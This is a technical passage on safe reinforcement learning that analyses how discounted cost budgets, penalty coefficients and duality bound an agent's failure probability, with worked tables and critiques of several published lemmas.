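The discount weights from step 0 to step T add up to (1 − γ_c^(T+1))/(1 − γ_c). Multiplying this sum by the tightened allowance gives δγ_c^T, so the tightened constraint is J_c ≤ δγ_c^T. This is the same budget as in Theorem 2 of Paternain and colleagues. The two constraints differ only in that J_c in Theorem 2 also includes costs after step T, which makes Theorem 2 stricter for runs that continue past step T.

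### Budgets for a thousand steps

The table shows what these formulas require for δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000. The untightened budget results from an equal allowance of δ/(T + 1) per step.

| Cost discount γ_c | Required budget δγ_c^T | κ | Untightened budget | Bound with the untightened budget, δκ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0000022 | 2,314 | 0.0050 | 116 |
| 0.999 | 0.018 | 1.72 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
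| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At γ_c = 0.99 the required budget is about two millionths. Because later failures are discounted more, an agent that falls at step 0 on one run in 463,000 uses the whole budget, and so does an agent that falls at step 1,000 on one run in twenty. The first agent is about 23,000 times safer than it needs to be.

The untightened budget of 0.0050 is far easier to meet, but its bound of 116 is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The budget itself is too loose, since an agent that is unsafe only at step 1,000, but on every run, has a J_c of 0.000043, less than a hundredth of what the budget permits. For this δ and T, the untightened bound is vacuous when the discount is below about 0.9955. Mestres and colleagues train their drone with γ_c = 0.99 and δ = 0.05 on ten-second episodes at 100 steps per second, which almost exactly matches the settings in the first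 row. They describe their guarantee as loose compared with the safety they measured.

With a cost discount of 0.999, the untightened budget still gives a useful bound of 0.086 on the failure probability, which is 0.036 above the target. An agent whose only danger is at step 1,000 reaches this bound, so the factor κ is exact. The simpler expression for the excess gives 0.068, nearly twice the 0.036 above.

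The factor κ also measures how strict the tightened budget is for an agent whose probability of being unsafe is the same at every step from 0 to T. The untightened budget limits this agent's expected number of unsafe steps to δ, as intended, while the tightened budget limits it to δ/κ. At γ_c = 0.999, tightening lowers the limit modestly, from 0.05 to 0.029, but at γ_c = 0.99 it lowers the limit to 0.00002. Tightening the budget at γ_c = 0.99 therefore protects against an agent whose risk is all at the end, but it holds an agent with constant risk to a limit more than two thousand times stricter than intended.

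Moving the discount closer to 1 avoids most of this. A discount of about 1 − 1/T keeps γ_c^T near 0.37, so the required budget is a little over a third of δ. For T = 1,000 and a discount of 0.9998, even the untightened constraint limits the failure probability to about 0.055. However, any discount close to 1 makes cost estimates noisier and convergence slower.

### How many steps a budget covers

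Designers often inherit a discount and a budget from an existing implementation. In that case they can solve the bound for the horizon. A budget d guarantees a failure probability of at most δ for all steps up to

T = ln(δ/d) / ln(1/γ_c),

rounded down, provided that d is no larger than δ and γ_c is below 1. With d = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 37 steps at γ_c = 0.9, 389 steps at 0.99 and 3,910 steps at 0.999. If γ_c equals 1, any budget up to δ covers every horizon over which the costs are summed.

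Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the budget, tightening the budget extends it slowly. Each halving of d adds 69 steps at γ_c = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ_c = 0.999, whatever the horizon was before. To extend the horizon from 389 steps to 3,910 at γ_c = 0.99, a designer would have to divide the budget by about 2 × 10¹⁵, and no measurement of costs could verify that a policy meets a budget that small.

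The formula gives no horizon if the budget is larger than δ, and the benchmark budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode always is.

The horizon is also a number of steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At γ_c = 0.99, the 389 steps last 7.8 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second and 3.9 seconds for one that acts 100 times a second. Doubling the control rate without changing the discount halves the time the guarantee covers. Replacing γ_c with its square root, about 0.995 here, restores the original time for the same budget.

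### A lemma that omits the factor

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) assert a result that would make the factor γ_c^T unnecessary when the discount is sufficiently large. They train an agent to recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records alone, because they cannot experiment on patients. The agent's learned model of how patients respond is reliable only for combinations of condition and treatment that resemble those in the records. A classifier flags all other combinations, and each flagged step has a cost of 1. They aim to avoid flagged steps through step H with a probability above 1 − β.

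Their Lemma 1 states that every risk level β has a discount threshold below 1 and a maximum horizon. If the discount is at or above the threshold and the horizon does not exceed the maximum, J_c ≤ β is enough to meet that risk level, so the budget is β instead of βγ_c^H. The lemma gives no formula for the threshold or the maximum horizon, so a designer could not calculate a setting from it.

The proof starts with the union bound, which is sound. It then compares J_c, summed over an unlimited run, with the undiscounted number of flagged steps up to H. J_c equals this count plus the discounted costs after step H, minus the amount by which discounting reduces the costs up to H. As γ_c rises, the discounted costs after H grow and the reduction shrinks towards 0. If the later costs are large enough to offset the reduction, J_c is at least the undiscounted count, so limiting J_c to β also limits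 the failure probability to β.

The later costs do compensate for some agents. If an agent has the same chance of a flagged step at every step forever, they compensate once γ_c reaches 1 − 1/(H + 1), which is about 0.999 for H = 1,000.

But the argument needs costs after step H, which the lemma does not assume. Yan and colleagues take the difference to be strictly positive at γ_c = 1, where it equals the expected number of flagged steps after H. For a policy that is never flagged after H, or a task that ends there, this number is 0, so nothing offsets the discounting of earlier costs at any discount below 1. Suppose β = 0.05 and H = 20, and a policy is flagged only at step 20, on 6 percent of runs. At γ_c = 0.99 its J_c is 0.049, so it meets the budget but not the chance constraint. A discount of 0.999 excludes this policy but still admits one that is flagged at step 20 on 5.1 percent of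 runs. The gap narrows as the discount approaches 1 and disappears only at 1.

The next step, which extends the result from one policy to all of them, has a related difficulty. Each policy has its own discount threshold, and Yan and colleagues take the least upper bound of these thresholds over a compact set of policies (roughly, a closed and bounded one). Compactness alone does not keep that bound below 1, because the thresholds can rise towards 1 along a sequence of policies whose costs after step H shrink to zero. An agent learning to avoid flagged steps may well produce such a sequence.

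Yan and colleagues call the last step of the argument, from the learned model to real patients, "heuristic". They recommend a modest horizon, so that model errors have little time to accumulate, and a discount close to 1, so that later costs provide some slack. They consider it reasonable to expect that the inequality will then hold. Their Corollary 1, which states that patients stay within the range of the records for H steps with high probability, relies on the lemma and therefore on this expectation.

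For the learned model, setting the budget to βγ_c^H fixes the argument for every policy, without any assumption about what happens after step H. With β = 0.05, H = 20 and γ_c = 0.99, this budget is 0.041, only slightly below the 0.05 that the lemma would allow. Extending the guarantee to patients would still require a proven bound on the difference between the model's predictions and patients' actual responses over those 20 steps.

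## How large the trade-off coefficient must be

Many designers fix λ instead of setting a budget, let the agent maximise J_r − λJ_c, and hope that λ is large enough. Geibel and Wysotzki object to large penalties because the designer does not know how likely the agent is to reach an error state. But if the designer knows how much reward is at stake, λ and γ_c give an upper bound on that probability. Under stronger assumptions, a finite λ rules out unsafe states.

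### A bound from the reward at stake

Suppose that some policy π₀ never incurs a cost, and that the reward returns of any two policies differ by at most R. Let π* be a policy that maximises J_r − λJ_c. It must score at least as high as π₀, so

J_r(π*) − λJ_c(π*) ≥ J_r(π₀).

It follows that λJ_c(π*) ≤ J_r(π*) − J_r(π₀) ≤ R, and therefore that J_c(π*) ≤ R/λ. Dividing by γ_c^T, as for a budget, gives

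P(τ ≤ T) ≤ R / (λγ_c^T).

This derivation uses only the definitions and holds whether or not the discounts are equal. It does not come from a published theorem, although *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison of reward and cost in a remark.

The designer can often calculate R in advance. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, R is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ_r). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ_r = 0.99, this bound is 100. The table uses R = 100 and T = 1,000.

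| Cost discount γ_c | Bound on the failure probability at λ = 10,000 | λ that lowers the bound to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.027 | 5,400 |
| 0.99 | 232 | 46 million |

At γ_c = 0.999, a coefficient of 10,000 keeps the failure probability below about 0.03. At γ_c = 0.99, the same coefficient guarantees nothing, because a certain fall at step 1,000 has a J_c of 0.000043 and lowers the agent's score by just 0.43. The agent would therefore accept that fall for an extra half point of reward. The last column is R divided by the budget δγ_c^T from the previous section, so lowering γ_c increases λ by the same factor that it shrinks the budget.

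The bound is exact if the agent can gain the full R by accepting a risk only at step T. The bound on J_c is also exact for the delivery robot at λ = 51, where the shortcut gains 2.30 in reward and the bound is 2.30/51 = 0.045. At λ = 100 the bound on J_c is 0.023, but the robot takes the corridor on every run and has a J_c of 0.

Often no policy is entirely free of cost. If the safest available policy has a discounted cost return of m, the same comparison gives J_c(π*) ≤ m + R/λ, and

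P(τ ≤ T) ≤ (m + R/λ) / γ_c^T.

With m = 0.005, γ_c = 0.999 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 0.041. Raising λ lowers the bound towards 0.014 but not below it, because a penalty cannot make the agent safer than the environment allows.

The bound also assumes that training has found the maximum. If the agent's score is ε below the maximum, R + ε replaces R. The designer can't reliably determine ε when training a neural network, so in practice the bound describes an agent that achieves the maximum score for the chosen λ, and the trained agent may do worse.

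### When a finite coefficient excludes failure

The delivery robot's J_c drops from 0.045 to 0 as λ passes 51 because neither of its routes has a cost in between. Randomising between the routes produces intermediate costs, but a random mixture never scores higher than the better of the two routes. More generally, suppose every candidate policy has a J_c of either 0 or at least a positive number m₊. Since J_c(π*) is at most R/λ, it must be 0 whenever λ is above R/m₊.

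Without such a gap, there may be no finite λ that is large enough. For example, the robot might be able to choose how close to the edge it drives, and earn an extra reward of √c by accepting a J_c of c. The score √c − λc is then highest at c = 1/(4λ²), which is small for a large λ but never 0. A proof that a finite penalty prevents failure therefore has to assume that the environment does not allow arbitrarily small nonzero risks.

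*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) derives the gap from deterministic dynamics. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A robot on a shelf is inside the kernel, but once it has driven over the ledge it is outside, even before it hits the floor. The paper assumes that every trajectory outside the kernel ends in failure within T_f steps, whatever the agent does. The agent receives a penalty p once, on failure, with the same discount γ as the reward, so p plays the role of λ.

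In this setting an agent that leaves the kernel pays at least pγ^T_f, measured from the moment after it leaves. Against this stands the reward it can collect before it fails. Their Theorem 2 gives a sufficient penalty for discrete time steps:

p* = [ g(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (a − b)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T_f.

Here g is the highest reward available outside the kernel, a is the highest reward for an action that leads outside, b is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state inside, and V_min is the lowest return of the best safe policy from any state in the kernel. The numerator compares the best case for an agent on its way to failure with the worst case for an agent that stays safe. For every p above p*, all optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the kernel and earn as much reward as the best safe policy, so raising the penalty further does not change the optimum. Massiani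 and colleagues still expect smaller sufficient penalties to work better in practice, because an arbitrarily large penalty can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

The exponent T_f is the number of steps from the point of no return, while the exponent T in the joint bound is the number of steps from the start of the run, so p* can exclude failure over an unlimited run even though the joint bound becomes useless as T grows. When reward and cost have the same discount, both shrink at the same rate, and an agent that reaches the ledge at step 1,000 weighs the fall against the reward exactly as it would at step 0. If the discounts differed, this weighting would depend on when the agent reached the ledge.

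Massiani and colleagues calculate the minimum penalty p* for the robot on the shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, which takes up to 5 units of time. It gains 1 unit of reward per unit of time while it is falling. A reward at time t has weight e^(−t/τ), so a larger time constant τ means a more patient agent. For τ = 1, their formula gives p* = 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and p* = 295 if it lasts 5, and no lower penalty works in this example.

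More patience does not always lower the penalty. With a fall of 1 unit, p* drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.9 at τ = 100. A very patient robot at the ledge gives more weight to the reward lost over the whole drive to the far end, which makes jumping off more attractive.

The required penalty also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues computed p* numerically at γ = 0.6 for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 at the target position with zero velocity, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave the same reward anywhere near the target radius, regardless of speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because the satellite could collect reward while speeding towards a crash. With a reward function that instead subtracted reward for speed and thrust, the required penalty was 136.

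Calculating p* requires the viability kernel, T_f and V_min, but designers rarely know the kernel accurately. Massiani and colleagues also point out that their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the value function, because updating the value of a state outside the kernel also changes the values inside it.

### Counting the steps to certain failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a simpler sufficient penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. In their example, a car is moving so fast and is so close to a pedestrian that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps whatever the agent does. For the car, H is at most the time it needs to stop.

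After a violation the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every step forever. The proof compares two returns:

1. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. Even if the agent earns r_max at every step until then, its return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
2. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
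3. The safe action is better if the second return exceeds the first, which holds when C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

H counts steps from the unsafe action in the proof, but from the irrecoverable state one step later in the paper's assumption. A designer who uses the assumption as written should therefore add one step to H.

Because the penalty C applies at every step, it is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), which can be compared with λ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this single penalty must exceed 10.6 for H = 10, 173 for H = 100 and 2.3 million for H = 1,000. At H = 10, a coefficient of 11 therefore rules out failure, while the joint bound requires a coefficient in the thousands to hold the failure probability to 5 percent over 1,000 steps. The smaller coefficient is enough because this result assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that failure follows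 a mistake quickly.

Negative rewards also make a large difference here. If r_min is −1 instead of 0, the single penalty for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 121, because the formula must cover an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step while it stays safe.

Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that has only a learned model of its environment. The model predicts a set of possible next states, which they assume always contains the true one. The agent evaluates each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Their working algorithm departs from this theory by averaging over several models, because planning for the worst one was too conservative and hampered exploration. It estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far and updates C by the formula, using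 a value of H that the designer chooses.

### Penalties in random environments

In a random environment an action may lead to failure only sometimes. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in an appendix. They call a state-action pair p-safe if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, fails with a probability below p. All other pairs are p-irrecoverable, and for those they assume that the agent fails within H steps with a probability of at least q, whatever it does. The agent prefers p-safe actions if C exceeds 0 and two thresholds, of which the first is

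[r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p).

This formula is valid only if qγ^H is greater than p. But the same appendix notes that q can be at most p, in which case the denominator is negative and the argument yields no usable penalty. The extension works if there is a gap between good and bad actions. For example, suppose every action either permits a failure probability below 0.1 or leads to failure within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must then exceed 1.56, which corresponds to a single penalty of 156, compared with 10.6 in the deterministic case.

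Even then, the guarantee covers each action separately. For example, an agent might repeatedly take an action that has a 5 percent chance of failure but leaves a safe retreat open. Each action is p-safe for p = 0.1, but if the agent never retreats, it is almost certain to fail over a long run.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, settle for a different goal in random environments, namely a penalty large enough that the optimal policy minimises the failure probability. They study undiscounted tasks in which every run eventually ends, either in an unsafe state or in a safe one. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

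- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end.
- The controllability K (they write C) measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference in failure probability from any state, and then the smallest such value over all pairs.

Under a literal reading of the definition, K is 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, for example if two corridors both avoid the staircase. The definition is only useful if K is the smallest non-zero difference.

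If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below both r_min and −(r_max − r_min)D/K, every optimal policy minimises the failure probability. The rewards that two policies collect before the end can differ by at most (r_max − r_min)D, and a policy that is not as safe as possible has a failure probability at least K higher than the minimum from some state. K times the penalty must therefore outweigh the difference in reward.

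The formula can give a penalty far larger than necessary. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.1 per step and earns 10 on delivery, without discounting. The shortcut then beats the corridor by 3.55 before any penalty and fails 5 percentage points more often, so a penalty of 71 is enough to make the corridor better. With D = 60, K = 0.05 and a reward range of 10, the formula gives 12,000. If the safest route is also the fastest, the robot takes it even with no penalty, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues overstate the converse when they say that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all reward functions.

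Measuring K and D requires the failure probabilities and durations of all policies, which are difficult to estimate from experience, according to the paper. The practical algorithm sets K to 1 and replaces the reward range times D with the difference between the highest and lowest values estimated so far, so the penalty increases as this difference grows.

For discounted tasks, the remark by Ganai and colleagues gives a threshold for their algorithm RESPO, which learns λ but needs an upper limit for it. They want the limit to be high enough that any reduction in expected cost takes priority over reward. In a finite environment with at most T steps per run, their condition is

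λ > R_max / ((1 − γ) γ^T H_Δ P_min),

where R_max is the largest reward, H_Δ is the smallest non-zero difference between two cost values, and P_min is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a particular state at a particular point in a run. For costs of 0 and 1, H_Δ is 1, and the formula is the joint bound with P_min in place of δ. Once the bound on the failure probability is below the smallest positive value that this probability can take, the failure probability must be 0.

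This reading holds only if some policy has zero cost. If every policy carries some risk, the failure probabilities of two policies may differ by much less than P_min (for example, 0.0100 and 0.0101 when P_min is 0.001), and the formula no longer ensures that the agent picks the safer one. The threshold is also very large for long runs. For rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.99 and P_min = 0.001, it is about 273,000 for T = 100 and 2.3 billion for T = 1,000.

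### A coefficient inside the reward

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses λ differently, to scale the output of a safety critic, Q_safe, which is a learned estimate of the discounted probability of failure. Its algorithm, SORL, multiplies positive rewards by 1 − λQ_safe and negative rewards by λQ_safe, which lowers the reward where the critic predicts danger. Failure still brings the penalty −C of Thomas and colleagues at every step.

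Their Theorem 1 assumes that failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, that safety violations are deterministic, and that r_min is negative and r_max positive. The optimal agent then prefers safe actions if

[r_max − (r_max + C)γ^x]/(1 − γ) < λ [ r_max Σ_{t=0}^{x−1} γ^t γ_s^(H−t) + γ_s r_min/(1 − γ) ],

where γ_s is the discount of the safety critic and x is the number of steps before failure that gives an unsafe trajectory its highest possible return. The value of x itself depends on λ, so the designer has to solve the condition numerically.

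When r_min is negative, the bracket on the right of the theorem's condition can be negative too, and dividing by it turns an apparent lower limit on λ into an upper limit. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, γ = 0.99, γ_s = 0.6, H = 10 and C = 0.5, the condition holds only for λ below about 7. This upper limit arises because λ also multiplies the negative rewards that the agent receives in safe states, so a large λ makes staying safe less attractive. A designer who raises λ as if it were a Lagrange multiplier may therefore lose the guarantee.

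### What a designer has to know

The table lists the conditions. Except in the last row, they are written in terms of a single penalty on failure, which is equivalent to λ when costs are 0 or 1 and runs end at the first unsafe state.

| Result | Assumptions | Sufficient condition | Can the designer know the quantities in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bound, for a failure probability of at most δ by step T | A policy with zero cost exists | λ ≥ R/(δγ_c^T) | Yes, from the limits on the reward |
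| Massiani and colleagues, no failure | Deterministic; failure within T_f steps of leaving the viability kernel; equal discounts | λ > p* | Rarely, because p* depends on the kernel and on the best safe policy |
| Thomas and colleagues, no failure | Deterministic; failure within H steps of an unsafe action; equal discounts | λ > [(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max]/(1 − γ) | Often, if physics limits H, as with a braking distance |
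| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lowest possible failure probability | Random; no discount; every run ends | λ > (r_max − r_min)D/K, and λ > −r_min | No, except in small, fully known environments |
| Ganai and colleagues, cost takes priority over reward | Random; finite; at most T steps | λ > R_max/((1 − γ)γ^T H_Δ P_min) | Partly; P_min requires the transition probabilities |
| Honari and colleagues, no failure | Deterministic violations; failure within H steps; r_min < 0 < r_max | The inequality above, which may be a lower or an upper limit | Partly; H is uncertain and x depends on λ |

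For a designer with a physical system, Thomas and colleagues' formula is the most usable of these, provided the system is nearly deterministic and H is short. The joint bound requires the least knowledge, but it only limits the failure probability, and it needs a cost discount close to 1 when the horizon is long.

### From a budget to its coefficient

Designers who accept a small positive risk usually start from a budget d and need the λ that goes with it. The theory of duality connects the two. For any λ ≥ 0, let

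g(λ) = max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ].

A policy that meets the budget has J_c ≤ d, so the λ term never lowers its score. Therefore g(λ) is at least the best reward return that the budget permits. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the minimized bound and that best return.

For the delivery robot with d = 0.02, g(λ) is 6.76 at λ = 40, 6.49 at λ = 51 and 6.67 at λ = 60. The best policy within the budget takes the shortcut on 44 percent of runs and earns a reward of 6.49. This equals the lowest value of g(λ), so the gap between them is zero.

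Paternain and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the gap is zero for discounted problems of this kind if rewards are bounded, policies are unrestricted and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires a policy with J_c strictly below d, which is impossible for a budget of 0 because costs are never negative. Massiani and colleagues show that a finite penalty can still exist in that case, but none exists for the robot that gains √c by driving closer to the edge.

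Slater's condition also limits how large the matching coefficient λ* can be. If π₀ has a cost return below d, its score at λ* cannot exceed the best reward return within the budget, which gives

λ* ≤ (best reward return within the budget − J_r(π₀)) / (d − J_c(π₀)).

For a π₀ with zero cost, the right side is at most R/d. A designer who sets λ slightly above R/d will meet the budget, by the joint bound, but may give up reward. For the delivery robot, R/d is 2.30/0.02 = 115. At that coefficient the robot always takes the corridor and earns 5.47 instead of 6.49.

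Finding λ* itself is harder because the designer does not have the curve that gives the best achievable reward return for each budget. λ* is the slope of that curve, the rate at which the return rises as the budget increases. At a given budget, it depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the best policy for that budget. Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights produces the same set of best compromises as varying the constraint levels, but that the relationship between weights and levels is not trivial and specifying the constraint is often considerably simpler.

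Many budgets can share the same coefficient. The delivery robot's curve is a straight line between its two routes, so λ* is 51 for every budget between 0 and 0.045. At λ = 51, all mixtures of the routes score equally well, including taking the shortcut on every run. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions. To meet a budget of 0.01, the agent may choose the unsafe action with a probability of about 0.1, but the only penalty that makes this optimal also makes every other probability from 0 to 1 optimal. Zero duality gap therefore guarantees only that some maximiser at λ* meets a positive budget, and the training algorithm may return one that exceeds it.

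Restricting the policy to a neural network adds an error. Theorem 4 of Paternain and colleagues applies to a network that can approximate any policy to within ε, meaning that the action probabilities in each state differ by at most ε in total. The optimal value of the network's dual problem falls short of the best unrestricted reward by at most (B + λ_ε)ε/(1 − γ), where B is the largest absolute reward and λ_ε is the matching coefficient for a slightly tighter constraint. With B = 1, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 5 for a coefficient of 50 and about 500 for a coefficient of 5,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so a bound of 500 is useless. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strict budgets, which tend to need large coefficients.

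Paternain and colleagues find λ with the multiplier update from the first section, starting at λ = 0. The constraint violation that drives the update is the slope of the dual function. Because this function is convex, small steps bring λ close to its best value if each round of training comes close to the maximum. Their limit on the number of rounds grows with the square of the distance between the initial λ and the best one. With the same step size, the limit is 10,000 times as high when the best λ is 5,000 as when it is 50.

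Geibel and Wysotzki start with an agent that minimises risk alone, whereas a search from λ = 0 starts with one that ignores risk. They maximise ξV − ρ, where V is the reward return, ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight on reward. Dividing by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ and does not change the best policy. When V and ρ have the same discount, V − ρ/ξ is the return of an agent that receives a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so 1/ξ is the trade-off coefficient λ. Their algorithm starts at ξ = 0, which corresponds to an infinite λ, and raises ξ until the risk of some state exceeds the permitted level, so it approaches that level from below.

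If the reward is discounted and the risk is not, using a fixed penalty in the reward is no longer equivalent to maximising the weighted sum, but the joint bound still applies with λ = 1/ξ and γ_c = 1. For R = 100 and ξ = 0.0001, if a policy maximises the weighted sum from a given starting state, its probability of ever failing from that state is at most 0.01 above the lowest achievable.

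## How the settings make an agent too cautious or too lax

A requirement that keeps the failure probability low may also exclude policies that are safe enough, so the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. The same requirement can admit dangerous policies if the danger comes at a different time.

### The same budget at different discounts

Costs are never negative, so raising γ_c never lowers a policy's discounted cost return. A policy that meets a budget at γ_c = 0.99 therefore also meets it at 0.9, but the reverse may not be true. For a fixed budget, raising γ_c can rule out policies, so the best reward return within the budget falls or stays the same.

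Take an agent that fails with the same probability h at every step and whose run ends at the first failure. It meets a budget d below 1 as long as

h ≤ d(1 − γ_c) / (1 − dγ_c).

The table gives this limit for d = 0.05.

| Cost discount γ_c | Highest permitted h | Failure probability over 1,000 steps at that h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.00053 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 0.000053 | 0.051 |
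| 0.9999 | 0.0000053 | 0.005 |

Suppose a designer wants a failure probability of at most 5 percent over 1,000 steps. The budget is about right at γ_c = 0.999, but at 0.99 it allows agents that fail on 41 percent of runs, and at 0.9999 it is about ten times too strict.

Many implementations change the budget along with the discount. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) starts from a limit d_rate on the share of steps that may be dangerous and assumes that the costs are spread evenly over the run. For a run of N steps the budget becomes

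d = d_rate (1 − γ_c^N)/(1 − γ_c) ≈ d_rate/(1 − γ_c).

With a limit of 10 percent of steps and γ_c = 0.99, this gives a budget of 10.

Dividing both sides of the constraint by the sum of the discount weights shows that the rescaled budget limits a weighted average of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. Raising γ_c shifts weight from early steps to late ones, but the weights still add up to 1, so a higher γ_c no longer makes the requirement stricter for every policy. If the probability of being unsafe is the same at every step, the average does not depend on γ_c.

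For other policies, raising the discount can either lower or raise the weighted average. Suppose an agent is unsafe during the first ten steps of every run and never again. In an endless task, its weighted average is 0.65 at γ_c = 0.9 but 0.096 at 0.99, so raising the discount brings it within the 10 percent limit, although it fails on every run. An agent that is always unsafe from step 100 on has an average of 0.00003 at γ_c = 0.9 and 0.37 at 0.99, so the same change puts it over the limit.

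The rescaled budget is also appropriate only when costs can recur. If the run ends at the first unsafe step, J_c cannot exceed 1, so every policy satisfies a budget of 10.

Another option is to leave the budget undiscounted and compare it with the actual cost of each episode when updating λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) does this because, when the safety critic was also used to update λ, its errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. One baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also does this, with γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 25. The budget then has its intended scale, but the policy still trains on discounted costs, so late dangers have little influence on which actions it learns to avoid.

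### Danger that comes later

Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. On the first it has a 1 percent chance of failing at step 10, and on the second a 1 percent chance of failing at step 300. At γ_c = 0.99, their discounted cost returns are 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0090 and 0.01 × 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.0005. A budget of 0.005 rules out the first route but allows the second, even though the robot is equally likely to fail on both. It would still allow the second route if the chance of failure there were 10 percent.

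With this budget, the constraint allows both routes if the cost discount γ_c is below about 0.933 and neither if it is above about 0.9977. Between those values, it allows only one.

A fixed trade-off coefficient λ has the same bias. It must exceed 111 to outweigh an extra reward return of 1 for the early danger, and about 2,040 for the late one.

The robot can also exploit the discount by waiting. If it has to cross a wet patch once and can choose when, waiting 69 steps at γ_c = 0.99 halves the discounted cost of the crossing but leaves the chance of a slip unchanged. When γ_r is also 0.99, waiting halves the discounted reward for the delivery too, so it is unattractive unless the robot must wait to stay within the budget. At γ_r = 0.999, the same delay reduces the reward by only 7 percent. A cost discount well below the reward discount therefore encourages an agent to postpone risks instead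 of avoiding them.

### Why safe policies fail the test

The budget δγ_c^T can make an agent too cautious because it assumes worst-case timing. A discount closer to 1 reduces this excess caution but makes cost estimates noisier. Knowledge about the task can also help. If all danger is known to be over by step 100, the budget can be δγ_c¹⁰⁰, which for δ = 0.05 and γ_c = 0.99 is 0.018 instead of the 0.0000022 required for T = 1,000. However, the guarantee no longer holds if that knowledge is wrong and a hazard can occur later, such as at step 500.

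Counting repeated visits to the unsafe region also makes the requirement too strict. Wagener and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first entry, but if the robot can recover and continue, its later failures are ignored. After one slip, the robot has no reason to leave the edge or to avoid the shortcut for the rest of the run.

Noise can also make the budget impossible to meet. If random disturbances give even the safest policy a small chance of failure at every step, failure is certain in the long run, and J_c approaches 1 as γ_c approaches 1. Suppose that chance is one in 100,000 and the budget is 0.01. The safest policy has a J_c of 0.0099 at γ_c = 0.999, just within the budget, and 0.091 at γ_c = 0.9999. No policy meets the budget when γ_c is above about 0.99901. A designer who raises γ_c to give late failures more weight may cross this threshold, and the multiplier then rises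 without limit.

A fixed horizon makes the requirement feasible, since the same policy fails within 1,000 steps with a probability of just under 0.01. However, the constraint then gives no protection after step 1,000, and the learned cost estimates have to account for the remaining time. Lowering γ_c also makes the requirement feasible but gives late failures less weight, while raising the budget permits more failures.

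### What a direct chance constraint gains

Chen and colleagues calculate how much reward an agent can lose when the designer limits the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the failure probability. They work with undiscounted runs from step 0 to step T, so the loss comes only from repeated visits. Their Lemma 2 orders three requirements from strictest to loosest:

1. the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ;
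2. the failure probability is at most δ;
3. the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ(T + 1).

Any policy that meets the first requirement also meets the second, by the union bound from earlier. Any policy that meets the second also meets the third, because a failed run has at most T + 1 unsafe steps.

Let V_sum be the best reward return under the first requirement and V_prob the best under the second. Theorem 1 states that

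V_sum ≤ V_prob ≤ V_sum + λ̂δT/(T + 1),

where λ̂ is the multiplier that matches the first requirement, written as a constraint on the average share of safe steps. The left inequality holds because the chance constraint allows every policy that the stricter requirement allows. For the right one, they loosen the first requirement to the third. The gains diminish as the constraint loosens, so the multiplier, which is the initial slope, limits the total gain. The proof assumes that the policy class is unrestricted, and a flexible neural network adds a small error.

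The loss is at most μδT, where μ = λ̂/(T + 1) is the reward value of one expected unsafe step. For δ = 0.05, T = 1,000 and μ = 0.2, the cumulative constraint reduces the agent's reward by at most 10 units. If every failed run has exactly one unsafe step, the first two requirements coincide and the agent loses no reward.

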